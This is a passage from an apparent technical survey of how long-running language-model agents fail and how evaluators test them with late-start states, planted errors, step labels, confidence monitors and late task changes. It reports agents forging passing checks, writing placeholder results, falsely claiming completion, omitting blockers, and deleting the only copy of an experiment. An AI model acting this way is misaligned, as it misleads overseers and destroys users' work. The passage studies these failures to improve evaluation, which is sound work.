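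The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Reinforcement learning may also have made them less likely to continue a pattern.

Reasoning may not give the same protection on harder problems. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks in *Contextual Drag* and found that failed attempts in the input lowered performance by 10–20%. The new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the failed ones. A failed solution may be harder to ignore than a wrong total because it gives the model a whole approach to copy.

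In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) moved the test to ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. They stopped agents a quarter or half of the way through a run and inserted up to three failed actions, with their error messages, into the record. The inserted actions changed nothing in the simulated house, and the agent had as many actions left as before. As a control, they inserted neutral turns of the same length.

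One failed action lowered success by 4.3–4.7 percentage points, compared with 0.9–2.3 for a neutral turn. Three failed actions lowered it by 8.2–8.8 points, compared with 5.6–5.9 for three neutral turns. Most of the harm from three failures therefore came from the added length. Across all the comparisons, the errors themselves lowered success by 1.9–3.8 points.

This is much smaller than the difference between ordinary runs. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40% of runs with no failed actions, but only 7% of runs where failures made up at least two fifths of the text. Hard tasks cause both failed actions and failed runs, so that difference is weak evidence about the effect of the record. The runs with the most failures may also have contained far more error text than the experiment added.

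Wang and colleagues also tried to prevent the errors by rewarding the agent during training for the share of its actions that were valid, as well as for completing the task. Qwen3-8B's success rate was 41% with both rewards and 31% with the completion reward alone. Having fewer errors in its history may have helped the agent, but an agent that makes fewer invalid actions also wastes fewer turns.

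Planted errors don't always affect the result. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers corrupted one step in a model's reasoning and made it continue from there. The model still reached the correct answer in 72% of cases, correcting the error in 27% and going on as if the error weren't there in 45%. A tester should check whether the agent used the planted error before concluding that it can recover from one.

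### When a clean record is false

Replacing an agent's record with an error-free one is a fair way to test whether a misleading history affects the agent only if the errors had no lasting effect on the environment. If they did, the clean record is also misleading because it doesn't match the state the agent starts from.

Pakhomov and colleagues showed this with agents that filled in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, after looking up the right entries. They froze 319 runs two thirds of the way through, each after the agent had saved a wrong entry. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over with one of four versions of the record.

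| Record | Share of the next few entries the new model got right |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| Unedited, with a neutral note added | 51% |
| Unedited, with a note that identified the error and gave the correct entry | 66% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had saved the correct entry | 44% |

Both the helpful note and the rewritten record contained the correct entry, but the rewritten record implied that the work was already done. This may explain why the new model left the wrong entry in place, but not why most of the loss came from other entries.

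The helpful note gave the answer for one entry, and most of the gain came from that entry. In a separate experiment, a note that pointed out the error without correcting it had no clear effect. An agent told only that there is an error may still be unable to fix it.

A second experiment used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The researchers stopped an agent just after it had changed a database, then either kept the change or undid it. Separately, they told the model that took over that the change had succeeded or failed. When the change had been undone, a false report of success lowered the completion rate from 45% to 28%. When the change had been kept, a true report of success raised the rate from 38% to 49%.

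To test whether the history misleads an agent after an error of this kind, a tester can compare three groups of runs. The first group has the error repaired in both the world and the record, and the second keeps it in both. The difference between their results shows the full effect of the error. The third group has the repaired world but the old record, so comparing it with the first shows how much of that effect comes from the record. The third group's results should be interpreted cautiously, because the old record does not match the repaired world.

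### Training backwards from the end

Late starts can also teach an agent to finish. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, with a reward only at the end. An agent that chooses at random earns the reward about once in a million runs. If it starts one choice from the end, it earns the reward half the time and soon learns that choice. When it then starts one choice earlier, it again has only one new choice to learn.

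Training an agent from late states first and earlier ones afterwards is called a *reverse curriculum*. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) describes two early forms. Reverse Curriculum Generation begins near the goal and gradually adds starting states further away. Backplay begins in the late states of a recorded demonstration and moves the start backwards, so one successful run can supply all the starting states. Robotics researchers still use the idea. In *RMTL* (2026), a robot gripper starts near the object and moves through five levels of increasingly difficult starting positions, advancing only when it succeeds reliably.

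A reverse curriculum should also make the agent less likely to lose the skills it needs in late states. Each time it succeeds from an earlier start, it passes through the later states again and practices them. An agent that always starts from the beginning gets no practice in late states until it can reach them.

Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a reverse curriculum to language model agents in *Depth Before Breadth*. They began training near the end of a successful run and moved the starting point back by a fixed number of steps whenever the agent became reliable. Once the agent could complete most tasks from the beginning, they used a second stage to train it on states it reached in its own runs.

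They also gave separate credit for reaching a good state and for finishing from it. They had the agent continue at least twice from each state $e$ that it reached partway through, and calculated the share of continuations that succeeded, $\hat V(e)$. They credited the steps leading to $e$ according to how far $\hat V(e)$ exceeded the group average, and judged each continuation against the others from the same state.

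Suppose one beginning leads to a state from which both continuations succeed, and another to a state from which only one does. The average success rate is 0.75, so the first beginning earns a credit of 0.25 and the second loses 0.25. In the second state, the successful continuation earns 1 and the failed one loses 1. A good ending therefore earns credit even after a poor beginning, which isn't true when every step in a run shares the credit for the run's final result.

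Du and colleagues tested the parts of their method on WebShop, a simulated online shop, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The backwards stage alone gave a success rate of 68.8%. Adding the agent's own states raised it to 74.7%, and splitting the credit in both stages raised it to 80.2%. GRPO, a standard method that trains from the beginning of each task, reached 56.8%. That figure comes from an earlier paper, so the comparison is less exact.

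The method needs successful runs to learn from and a way to restore their intermediate states. Restoring a state is practical in a simulated shop or a code repository, but much harder when the agent has sent real emails or spent real money.

### States the agent would not reach itself

Saved states from successful runs may be easier than those the agent reaches on its own. Suppose an agent finishes from 95% of tidy states and 50% of messy ones. If nine tenths of the saved states are tidy, it finishes from about 90% of them. If only two fifths of the states in its own runs are tidy, it finishes from 68% of those. A tester could mistake this gap for the effect of a misleading history, although the agent's success rate for each kind of state is the same in both cases.

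The same mismatch limits training. During the backwards stage, the agents that Du and colleagues trained increasingly followed the example runs. By the end, eight attempts from the same start led to an average of 2.2 different states, down from 4.1. When training moved to the agents' own runs, the number rose to 6.7. The 5.9-point gain from this second stage suggests that the examples had left out states the agents needed to learn.

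Artificial errors are not a good substitute for an agent's own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, planted errors in chains of reasoning and trained models to notice and correct them. The training brought no significant improvement, even on simple tasks. The models were much worse at correcting their own errors than the planted ones, although the planted errors included many of the same kinds. Even when a model noticed its mistake, it often repeated it.

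The agent for the card game Slay the Spire 2 restarts from points in its own past runs, including failed ones. It restarts more often in the kinds of situation where its complete runs fail. This focuses practice more on the agent's weaknesses, but some of those states may already be unwinnable, and a late-start test should leave those out.

An evaluation should report results from other agents' states separately from results from the tested agent's own states. If the agent can finish from other agents' states but not from its own, and removing its record makes no difference, it probably can't recover from the situations it creates. More practice on tidy endings would then help little.

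A weak agent may reach too few late states on its own for this comparison. In NetHack, the network rarely left the first level, so Wołczyk and colleagues started it from the points where the expert program had entered the deeper levels. Their results show how well it played after the expert's preparation, and it might have played worse after its own.

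## Finding where long runs by language model agents go wrong

A late-start test can show that an agent fails from the states it creates, but not which of its steps created them. To find out, someone has to judge every step of complete runs.

Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs in this way. In 1,851 of them, agents worked on tasks by typing commands into a Linux terminal, which the researchers call computer use. In 565, agents worked on reported problems in real software, and in 102 they analysed biological data. The terminal and software runs came from models released in 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so current agents may make mistakes at different rates.

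### Labelling a run step by step

1. Divide the run into steps. Each consists of the agent's reasoning, its action and the result that came back. Judge only the reasoning and the action, since the agent doesn't choose the result.

2. Read forwards and mark each step right or wrong, counting only mistaken decisions that led away from a solution. Reading forwards makes it easier to ignore what the agent only found out later.

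3. Record the earliest wrong step as the first mistake. If no step qualifies, record none, even if the run failed.

4. Decide whether each later mistake is fresh or inherited, and note which earlier step an inherited one came from. In an example from Wang and colleagues in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, an agent builds a table and forgets to leave out deleted records. Every analysis that reuses the table is then wrong, but only the first step is a fresh mistake.

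5. Have two people label the runs independently, and measure how far they agree before a third person settles the differences.

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two people agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The annotators reached 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step came first. If chance alone would produce agreement on half the runs, a kappa of 0.77 means that they agreed on 88.5%.

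People located the mistakes, but two language models sorted them into types and decided whether each was fresh or inherited. The models agreed less well on whether a mistake was fresh (0.64), and poorly on which of 88 types it was (0.30). The figures for fresh and inherited mistakes are therefore less certain than those for where runs first went wrong.

Step labels also miss some failures. In 43% of the failed runs, the annotators found no single decisive mistake. These runs got worse gradually, through several weak decisions. An evaluator who studies only first mistakes leaves these runs out, and should at least report how many there were.

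The labels can also miss harmful actions, because annotators judge only whether a step leads away from solving the task. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still counted as solved. A separate safety review found 65 unsafe actions, 54% of them in steps the annotators had marked correct. Many came late in long runs, when agents deleted files to free up resources. Evaluators who care about such damage need a second label for it.

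### Fresh and inherited mistakes

In failed runs, 58% of mistakes in the first third were new, compared with 46% in the middle third and 39% in the last.

An agent could show this decline in the share of fresh mistakes without becoming more careful. If it made fresh mistakes at a constant rate, the share would still fall as inherited mistakes accumulated. The total number of mistakes did rise from one third to the next. With 100 mistakes in the first third and 150 in the last, for example, the number of fresh ones would be almost the same, at 58 and 59. The share also has to start high, because the first mistake in a run has no earlier one to follow from.

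To look for a weak last phase, an evaluator should instead divide the number of new mistakes in each phase by the number of steps in it, then compare these rates across phases for steps of similar difficulty. Unlike the first-mistake rate, this calculation can use runs that have already gone wrong, so it provides more data on the last phase. Its weakness is that an agent that has already made mistakes may face harder decisions than one that hasn't.

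Separating the two kinds of mistake also changes which fault looks most urgent. Bad actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetitions, made up 45% of all mistakes, but only about a third of them were fresh. Among first mistakes, reasoning and planning errors were about twice as common as bad actions. For example, an agent that wrongly assumes a program is present may run five commands that all fail. Teaching it to write better commands would do little to help, but checking for the program at the start would prevent all five errors.

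### How one mistake makes the next more likely

Rahman and colleagues also found that, in software engineering, agents made a mistake in 3.0% of steps right after a correct step and in 40.4% of steps right after a wrong one.

A simple model can show what these two rates imply for a long run. Suppose that an agent's chance of a mistake depends only on whether its previous step was correct. If $p_t$ is the chance that step $t$ is wrong, then

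$$p_{t+1} = 0.030\,(1-p_t) + 0.404\,p_t.$$

An agent that begins in a correct state has a 3.0% chance of error at its first step. The chance rises to 4.1% at the second step, 4.5% at the third and 4.7% at the fourth. It then settles at

$$\frac{0.030}{1 - 0.404 + 0.030} \approx 4.8\%.$$

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
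| Level at which the model settles | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Share of all steps labelled wrong | 4.3% | 10.9% |

The last two rows nearly match, mostly because the transition rates and the overall share are calculated from the same labels. The match therefore doesn't confirm that the model describes how agents behave.

The model's predicted error rate levels off within a few steps, and the software and terminal runs averaged about 30 steps, so the model predicts almost the same rate in the middle and last thirds. It can't by itself explain why mistakes kept becoming more common, or why the fresh share fell from 46% to 39% between those two thirds.

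Something else must differ between the thirds. Later steps may be harder, or the agent's skill may fall as its record grows. Counting only failed runs could also contribute. An agent has less time to repair a late mistake than an early one, so runs with late mistakes are more likely to fail and be counted.

The rise in the error rate from 3.0% after a correct step to 40.4% after a wrong one could occur even if one mistake doesn't cause another. For example, an agent might err on 45% of steps in a tenth of its runs and on 0.5% of steps in the rest, with no step affecting the next. Pooling these runs gives an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 41% after a wrong one, very close to the measured values. A mistake would then mainly be a sign that the run was one of those with a high error rate.

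The step labels could help tell these explanations apart. One could measure the error rate on steps that come immediately after a wrong step followed by a correct one. If only the previous step matters, that rate should be back at about 3%. In the imagined mixture of good and bad runs, it would still be 38%.

If mistakes cause further mistakes, repairing the state or the record soon after an error should help, as the experiments with planted errors suggest. If some runs are instead bad throughout, it may be better to find out what is different about those tasks, or to start again.

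### How early the decisive mistake comes

An agent can also fail a task because of a mistake near the beginning. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a small language model answer questions by following links through a network of facts. The model chose whichever next link looked best. On average, it first strayed from all of the best routes at step 1.6, and after that it reached the right answer only 5.4% of the time.

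The researchers tested whether the first choice was responsible by forcing the first move. Different ways of choosing the later moves performed equally well after a correct first move, and all of them failed after a tempting but bad one.

The researchers' remedy, FLARE, simulates possible continuations and uses the results to choose the next move, much as a chess engine does. It delayed the first error to step 3.2 on average and raised the recovery rate to 29.7%. These gains depend partly on the setting, because FLARE could predict exactly where each link would lead. An agent that edits software or browses the web usually can't predict the results of its actions so exactly.

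Step 1.6 also isn't as early as it sounds. Many of the questions needed only one to four links, so the error often came halfway through the task or later. Longer runs give a more varied picture:

| Failed runs with a marked first mistake | Average length | Average position of the first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 27.8 steps | Step 17.8 |
| Computer use | 34.8 steps | Step 12.4 |

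In the software engineering runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, the first mistake typically came after the midpoint, and in computer use it came about a third of the way through. These positions alone don't show whether the agents became less reliable as they went on, because the rate of first mistakes at each step also depends on how many runs reached that step without one. But they do show that fixing only the first few decisions would leave many of the mistakes in software engineering uncorrected.

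After FLARE removed many early errors, a larger share of the remaining failures came from loops and early stopping, but these didn't necessarily become more common. If a method cuts failures from 100 to 50 and leaves the same ten loops, the share of failures caused by loops rises from 10% to 20%. The classification also used only 50 failed runs for each method and set of questions.

The HORIZON benchmark, from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, makes tasks longer by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. Its dataset contains more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success fell slowly at first as tasks got longer, then sharply. The sharp drop came after very little lengthening on websites, but later on operating systems and databases.

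Like METR's curve, HORIZON's success curves don't show when in a run an agent failed, but its classification of failures is more useful here. Major causes included planning errors and forgetting instructions that were still in the agent's input. In one example, an agent filtered a shop's products to show only new ones, but many pages later it added a refurbished item to the cart.

The agent made that mistake late, even though it had understood the instruction at the start. To test for this kind of forgetting, an evaluator could restore the state just before the purchase and repeat the instruction in some runs. If the agent chose correctly more often in those runs, the remedy would be to remind it of its constraints before the final steps, since more practice with checkouts would not address the cause.

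### Three ways to end badly

Agents end runs badly in three main ways.

| Ending | What the agent does | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Ends the run although work remains and it has the means to continue | Resume from the final state and see whether the agent can finish |
| Not stopping | Repeats itself, or carries on after the work is complete, until a limit ends the run | Test saved states for completion and look for repeated actions that change nothing |
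| Reporting success falsely | States or implies that unfinished or faulty work is complete | Compare each claim in the final report with an independent check |

An evaluator should record when the agent stopped separately from what it reported, because an agent that stops early may still be honest about it. It may report that two tests still fail, so that someone else can continue the work, or it may wrongly report that everything passes, and the remaining failures may go unnoticed.

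In Rahman and colleagues' classification, faults in ending a run appeared almost only in the last third, where they made up about 6% of mistakes. These faults included claiming completion too soon, giving up and failing to submit an answer. Faulty checking, such as using a weak test or ignoring a failed one, made up another 4%. Both problems are distinctive of the last phase, but bad actions and reasoning still accounted for 78% of late mistakes.

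Reporting bad endings as a share of all mistakes can make them look rarer than they are, because a run may contain dozens of faulty commands but ends only once. The share of runs with each kind of ending would be a better basis for choosing what to repair.

#### Endings that look correct

About 84% of the failed software and terminal runs ended on a step the annotators had marked correct. The figure was 71% in software engineering and 88% in computer use, so a person who read only the last step would have missed most of the failures.

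This result is weak evidence about whether agents do worse at the end of a run than at the start. The annotators marked 91% of all steps correct, so most final steps would have been marked correct even if they were no different from the rest. Not every such ending is a false report, either, since a run might stop at a time limit just after the agent sensibly opened a file.

#### Loops

Albayaydh and colleagues describe research in which web agents lost track of their goal and got stuck in loops. In another study they review, coding agents in long conversations reread files, repeated tool calls that had already failed, and wrote summaries they didn't need. This material left less room in the agents' input for useful information.

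Repeating an action can be reasonable, as when an agent checks every minute whether a long calculation has finished. A rule for detecting loops should therefore test whether anything changed between attempts, including the command, the environment and the information available to the agent. After several attempts with no change, the program running the agent can require a new approach or stop the run.

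Some loops involve more than one agent. Wang and colleagues discuss, in connection with HORIZON, an incident in which two agents relayed messages to each other indefinitely, and neither had a condition for ending the exchange. Adding one would fix that problem more directly than improving how the agents handle each message.

#### False reports of success

Some agents in the 2,518 runs invented their results by writing placeholder solutions, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check. This happened most often in open-ended tasks that had no automatic check to expose it.

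Other false reports come from poor checking. An agent may run a test that doesn't cover the user's request, see it pass and sincerely report success. The evaluator can separate the two cases by looking in the run for evidence that contradicted the report. An agent that saw a failed test and reported a pass needs a different remedy from one that never ran a suitable test.

Newer models still leave out important facts. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that these models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem in a section called "Blocker Deception".

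Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, so the models can evidently report many of the obstacles when told to. Before retraining an agent, an evaluator could try a similar instruction that requires it to list every missing input, failed check and unfinished part in its final report. The evaluator should still compare the list with the run, because the agent can leave things out of the list too.

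### What an agent's confidence reveals

If agents could tell during a run that they were going to fail, a monitor could step in early. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can, using five open-weight models on research questions. The agents could make up to 80 tool calls to search the web and read pages, and they stated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step.

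The researchers used *AUROC*, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failed one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every successful run has a higher confidence score than every failed one.

Stated confidence averaged 0.85 at the final step. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on the model's word probabilities exceeded 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Combining five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

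An agent's confidence can fall during a useful step, partly because agents often change direction. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It started with the ambassador clue at 70% confidence, then turned to the Nobel prize. Its confidence had fallen to 55% by the time it combined the clues, but that search led to the right person, and the agent finished at 95%. A monitor that stepped in when the agent was least confident would have interrupted the search that found him.

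Li and colleagues detected at least one change of direction in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research questions, and an average of 8.5 per run. They looked for phrases such as "try a different approach". Compared with human labels, this method missed about a quarter of the steps on which agents changed direction, but made almost no false detections.

Before the last change of direction, confidence had almost no relation to the result. Within five steps afterwards, the correlation had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5. This fits the explanation, but the steps after the last change are also closer to the end of the run, so the agent may have found more evidence by then. A stronger test would compare steps equally far from the end, some before a change of direction and some after.

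Coding tasks gave better early warnings. In terminal tasks, the halfway scores for three models ranged from 0.66 to 0.78, and the final scores from 0.79 to 0.87. Agents changed direction less often in these tasks. An early problem is also more likely to affect the result than in a web search task, because commands, unlike searches, can alter files that the agent later depends on.

Agents' confidence can help rank runs even when it is far too high. Halfway through the research tasks, agents were 77% confident on average but succeeded only 31% of the time. An evaluator should therefore base any confidence threshold on past results rather than treat 90% confidence as a 90% chance of success.

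### Retrying a finished run

Li and colleagues compared two ways of acting on low confidence. The first interrupted the agent whenever its confidence fell below 80% and had it reflect and make a new plan. The second let the agent finish, then restarted the task if its final confidence was below 90%. On each new attempt, the agent was told that its previous answer was probably wrong.

Restarting gave more accurate answers than interrupting when both used similar numbers of steps, counting the steps of every attempt. This was true for both models tested and all three sets of questions. Accuracy also kept rising with further attempts, up to a limit of ten.

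Waiting helps by reducing false alarms. About 62 in every 100 runs failed. With a threshold of 90%, a check halfway through would flag roughly 60 of those failures, but also 33 of the 38 successes. With the same threshold, a check at the end would flag about 47 failures and only six successes.

The final check still lets roughly 15 failures through with high confidence. Agents that confidently report false success are the hardest to catch this way, because the signal comes from the agent that made the mistake. A test that doesn't depend on the agent's opinion is better whenever one exists.

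Research tasks are also easier to restart than tasks with lasting effects, such as making payments. In coding tasks, the evaluator should restore the original files before each attempt. Otherwise, the retry tests whether the agent can recover from its earlier work, which is a different skill.

### Finding mistakes automatically

People can't label every step of every run, so evaluators would like another model to do it. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in runs that people had labelled. The best of them found the exact step in 27% of failed software runs and 32% of failed terminal runs. On the much shorter science runs, the best result was 63%.

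The models often came within a few steps of the mistake. GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 22% of the software runs and came within three steps in 49%. Such a model can help a person decide where to start reading, but its labels are too inaccurate for estimating error rates by phase. If its accuracy depends on where in the run the mistake occurs, its labels could make an agent look weak in a phase where it isn't.

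Judging only whether a run contained a mistake was easier, but the models erred in different directions. In software engineering, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the faulty runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the faulty runs. Switching from one judge to the other could considerably change the measured failure rate of the same agent.

The researchers then trained Scout, a *verifier*, which is a model that checks another model's work. Scout has four billion parameters, which is small for a language model. It first learned from written explanations of the human labels, then labelled runs itself and was rewarded for matching the annotators.

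The reward had to stop Scout from calling everything correct. Let $R_c$ be the share of correct steps that it accepts, and $R_i$ the share of wrong steps that it catches. A verifier that accepts every step has $R_c=1$ and $R_i=0$. Averaging the two would give it half marks for finding nothing, so the researchers multiplied them, which gives zero. For a failed run, the full reward was

$$0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,V,$$

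where $V$ is 1 if Scout's verdict on the whole run is right and 0 otherwise. The second term lets Scout learn something from a run even before it can find any of the individual mistakes.

Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger models. To test whether this ability could improve an agent's results, the researchers had Scout choose among several finished attempts at the same task.

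| Tasks | One attempt | Attempt chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 67.4–81.8%, depending on the agent | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6–76.8%, depending on the agent | 78.0% |
| BixBench | 50.1% | 53.2% |

The gain was large on terminal tasks, which supplied most of Scout's training data, and much smaller on software engineering. Scout was not trained on the biological data analysis in BixBench, so the gain of about three points there suggests that some of its skill transfers. The terminal result is based on only 89 tasks, so a few different choices would change it noticeably.

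Extra attempts don't help if nobody can recognise the successful one. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of ten leading agents in which neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably improved results. One reason was that the agents couldn't reliably tell which of their attempts had solved the task.

A verifier used this way doesn't make the agent better at finishing. If the agent finishes properly in one attempt out of five, Scout may find that attempt, but it has no good attempt to choose when the agent stops early every time. An evaluator should therefore report the agent's success on a single attempt alongside the result after selection, and include the resources used by all the attempts that Scout rejected.

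Scout could also check a run in progress, so the agent could undo a mistake before building on it. Rahman and colleagues propose this but tested Scout only for choosing among finished runs. Their other results suggest that a warning alone may achieve little. In software engineering, agents solved about three quarters of the tasks in which they had made a mistake, whether or not they noticed it. In computer use, they solved 18% when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. The researchers attribute the difference between the two kinds of task to feedback, because a failing software test can show what is still wrong and a passing one can confirm the repair. A monitor for terminal tasks may therefore need to supply such a test with its warning.

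## Changing the task late on purpose

An agent that finishes well from a saved late state may still fail if the task changes near the end. It then has to notice the change, drop a plan it has already partly carried out, and redo some of its work, often with less time left.

An agent has to act on a change as well as notice it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent that was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. In a failed run, the old starting point stayed in the map's search form, so the agent reported times for the wrong route. In a successful run, the agent corrected the form and recalculated.

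Dropping a plan also takes two skills: giving up the old goal and choosing a good new one. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a task that measures how long people stay with a goal after a better one appears. The model Qwen3 32B persisted about as long as people did but completed fewer goals, possibly because it chose worse alternatives after giving up a goal.

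### The late-change test

1. Choose a change that matters but leaves the task solvable. An agent that ignores it should fail, and one that responds well should still be able to succeed.

2. Choose an early and a late point for the change, preferably at milestones in the task. In *DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark in which users revise their goals at milestones, the first revision came 56.8% of the way through a run on average, with a standard deviation of 28.5 points. A change at a fixed percentage would therefore reach different agents at quite different stages.

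3. Let the agent work until it reaches one of these points, save the state, make the change and let the agent continue. Allow the same number of further steps or tokens after an early change as after a late one.

4. Add a *no-change control*, in which the agent continues from the same late state with the original task.

5. Add a *known-from-the-outset control*, in which a fresh copy of the agent starts in the late state with the new requirement as part of its first instructions and no record of the old plan.

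| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Early change and late change | The overall effect of timing |
| Late change and no change | The total harm from the change, allowing for how well the agent finishes from that state anyway |
| No change and known from the outset | The difficulty of the new requirement, including any work the agent must redo |
| Late change and known from the outset | The difficulty of noticing the change and dropping the old plan |

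Equal budgets don't make runs with early and late changes equally easy. After an early change, the agent still has most of the original work to do, while after a late one it may have more to undo. The budget should be large enough that few runs in either group reach the limit.

Here is an invented example. An evaluator makes 200 runs in each group, and the agent succeeds in 60% of them after an early change and 45% after a late one. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of

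$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{200} + \frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{200}} \approx 0.049,$$

or about 5 points. The 95% interval runs from about 5 to 25 points, so the late change probably does more harm. With 50 runs per group, the standard error would be about 10 points and the interval would include zero.

Suppose the agent also succeeds in 80% of the no-change runs and 70% of the runs in which it knew the new requirement from the start. The late change then lowers the success rate by 35 points. The new requirement and the extra work account for 10 of them, and the other 25 come from having to notice the change and drop the old plan. More practice at finishing from late states would recover few of those 25 points.

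If the agent finishes less often from late states even when the task doesn't change, the gap in success between early and late changes will include that weakness. A second no-change control, starting from the early state, can remove it. If that control also succeeds 80% of the time, the early change lowers success by 20 points and the late change by 35, so the late change still does 15 points more harm. The standard error rises to about 6 points because the estimate now depends on four groups.

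### New information during reasoning

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) gave a language model new information at different points in its reasoning about a problem. They altered mathematics and programming problems so that the answer changed, then wrote an update that restored the original problem. In one altered problem, a jury gives each band a score from 0 to $y$, and the update corrects the range to 1 to $y$.

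The researchers recorded a model's full reasoning, then cut it off 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, inserted the update and let the model continue. Because they tested each problem at all five positions, differences in problem difficulty can't explain a difference between early and late updates.

Accuracy generally fell as the update came later, in some cases by up to 60%. A common failure was what Wu and colleagues call *self-doubt*, in which the model questioned whether the update was right and kept working on the altered problem. Self-doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the errors when the update came at the 30% point. Another language model classified these errors and agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of 50.

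The researchers added a short passage to the update, written in the model's own voice, saying that the model had verified the update came from the user and needed to revise its reasoning. This eliminated the loss of accuracy on the two easier sets of mathematics problems, but only reduced it on competition mathematics and programming. A paraphrase of the passage worked about equally well.

With this passage, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on programming problems stayed level wherever the update came. Its total reasoning, including the part before the update, never exceeded 110% of its usual length. A late update therefore doesn't always force a model to start again.

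The experiment includes a version of the known-from-the-outset control, since the models also solved the original problems without interruption. In that control they started without any half-finished reasoning, so the comparison measures the difficulty of changing course together with any harm from the earlier work.

The models also had to revise only their own reasoning, whereas an agent that has edited files or filled in forms must change those too. Wu and colleagues tested mainly open-weight models, because the interfaces of closed models don't let outsiders insert text into the reasoning.

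### Environments that move on

*Gaia2* (2026), from Meta Superintelligence Labs, tests agents in simulated consumer apps, where events can change the environment without waiting for the agent to act. It runs on a platform described in *ARE* (2025). Some tasks require the agent to respond to an event or act at a particular time. An automatic checker examines every action that changes something.

Gaia2's design tests whether an agent keeps checking its surroundings, but the events follow each scenario's own schedule. The same event doesn't come early in some runs and late in others, so a low score can't show that late changes are especially difficult.

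*When Tools Fail* (2026) describes a benchmark that makes tools fail during a task, for example by returning an error or a believable but wrong result. The fault affects whichever suitable tool the agent chooses first, so the agent can't avoid it by taking another route. Every model receives the same faulty response, but the benchmark doesn't separately vary its timing, which depends on when the agent reaches that tool.

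*When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) compares the same tasks with and without a change in what the user wants. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.59 without a change, and its score fell by 0.25 in the easy version of the changed tasks and by 0.41 in the hard version. This comparison measures the total harm, but it groups the results by difficulty rather than by timing.

A change can also affect what the agent reports. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), experimenters withdrew a tool that an agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports that the step was complete rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The experimenters made both changes together, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the increase.

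### The same change at nine points

In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to a late-change test. They let a coding agent begin a task, saved its files and history, and continued from that state twice, once with a change and once without. They did this for 120 scenarios at nine points each, with 17 coding agents. Every continuation had a budget of one million tokens, whether the change came early or late.

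The changes included edits by a colleague, expired access to a tool, revised goals and outdated test results. To succeed, the agent had to complete the current task and preserve any work that was still valid. In one case, a colleague added a programming interface to the web framework Django. GPT-5.6 Sol used the interface at first, but later removed it while fixing the original problem. All 39 original tests passed, but the agent had failed to preserve the colleague's work.

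All 17 agents did worse after the changes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the unchanged continuations and 25% of the changed ones. This gap overstates the harm somewhat, because the changed runs also had to pass extra checks. For example, an agent could fail for not looking at the current state before its first edit, even if its code was correct.

The comparison between early and late changes is fairer in this respect, because both had the extra checks. Huang and colleagues used a paired score, which normally requires success both with and without the change. They compared the average of the last three points with that of the first three:

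| Agent | Paired success at all points | Late minus early |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.3% | −20.1 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16.9% | −15.4 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.8% | −11.9 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3% | −12.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.6% | +1.6 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 7.1% | +2.2 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 5.3% | +3.0 points |

Huang and colleagues give no margins of error. Each average covers 360 continuations, so if the results were independent, the standard error of the gap would be roughly 3 points for GPT-6 Astra and 2 for the weaker agents. But many scenarios share the same code, so the results aren't independent. Even so, the drops for the four strongest agents look real, while the small gains could easily be due to chance.

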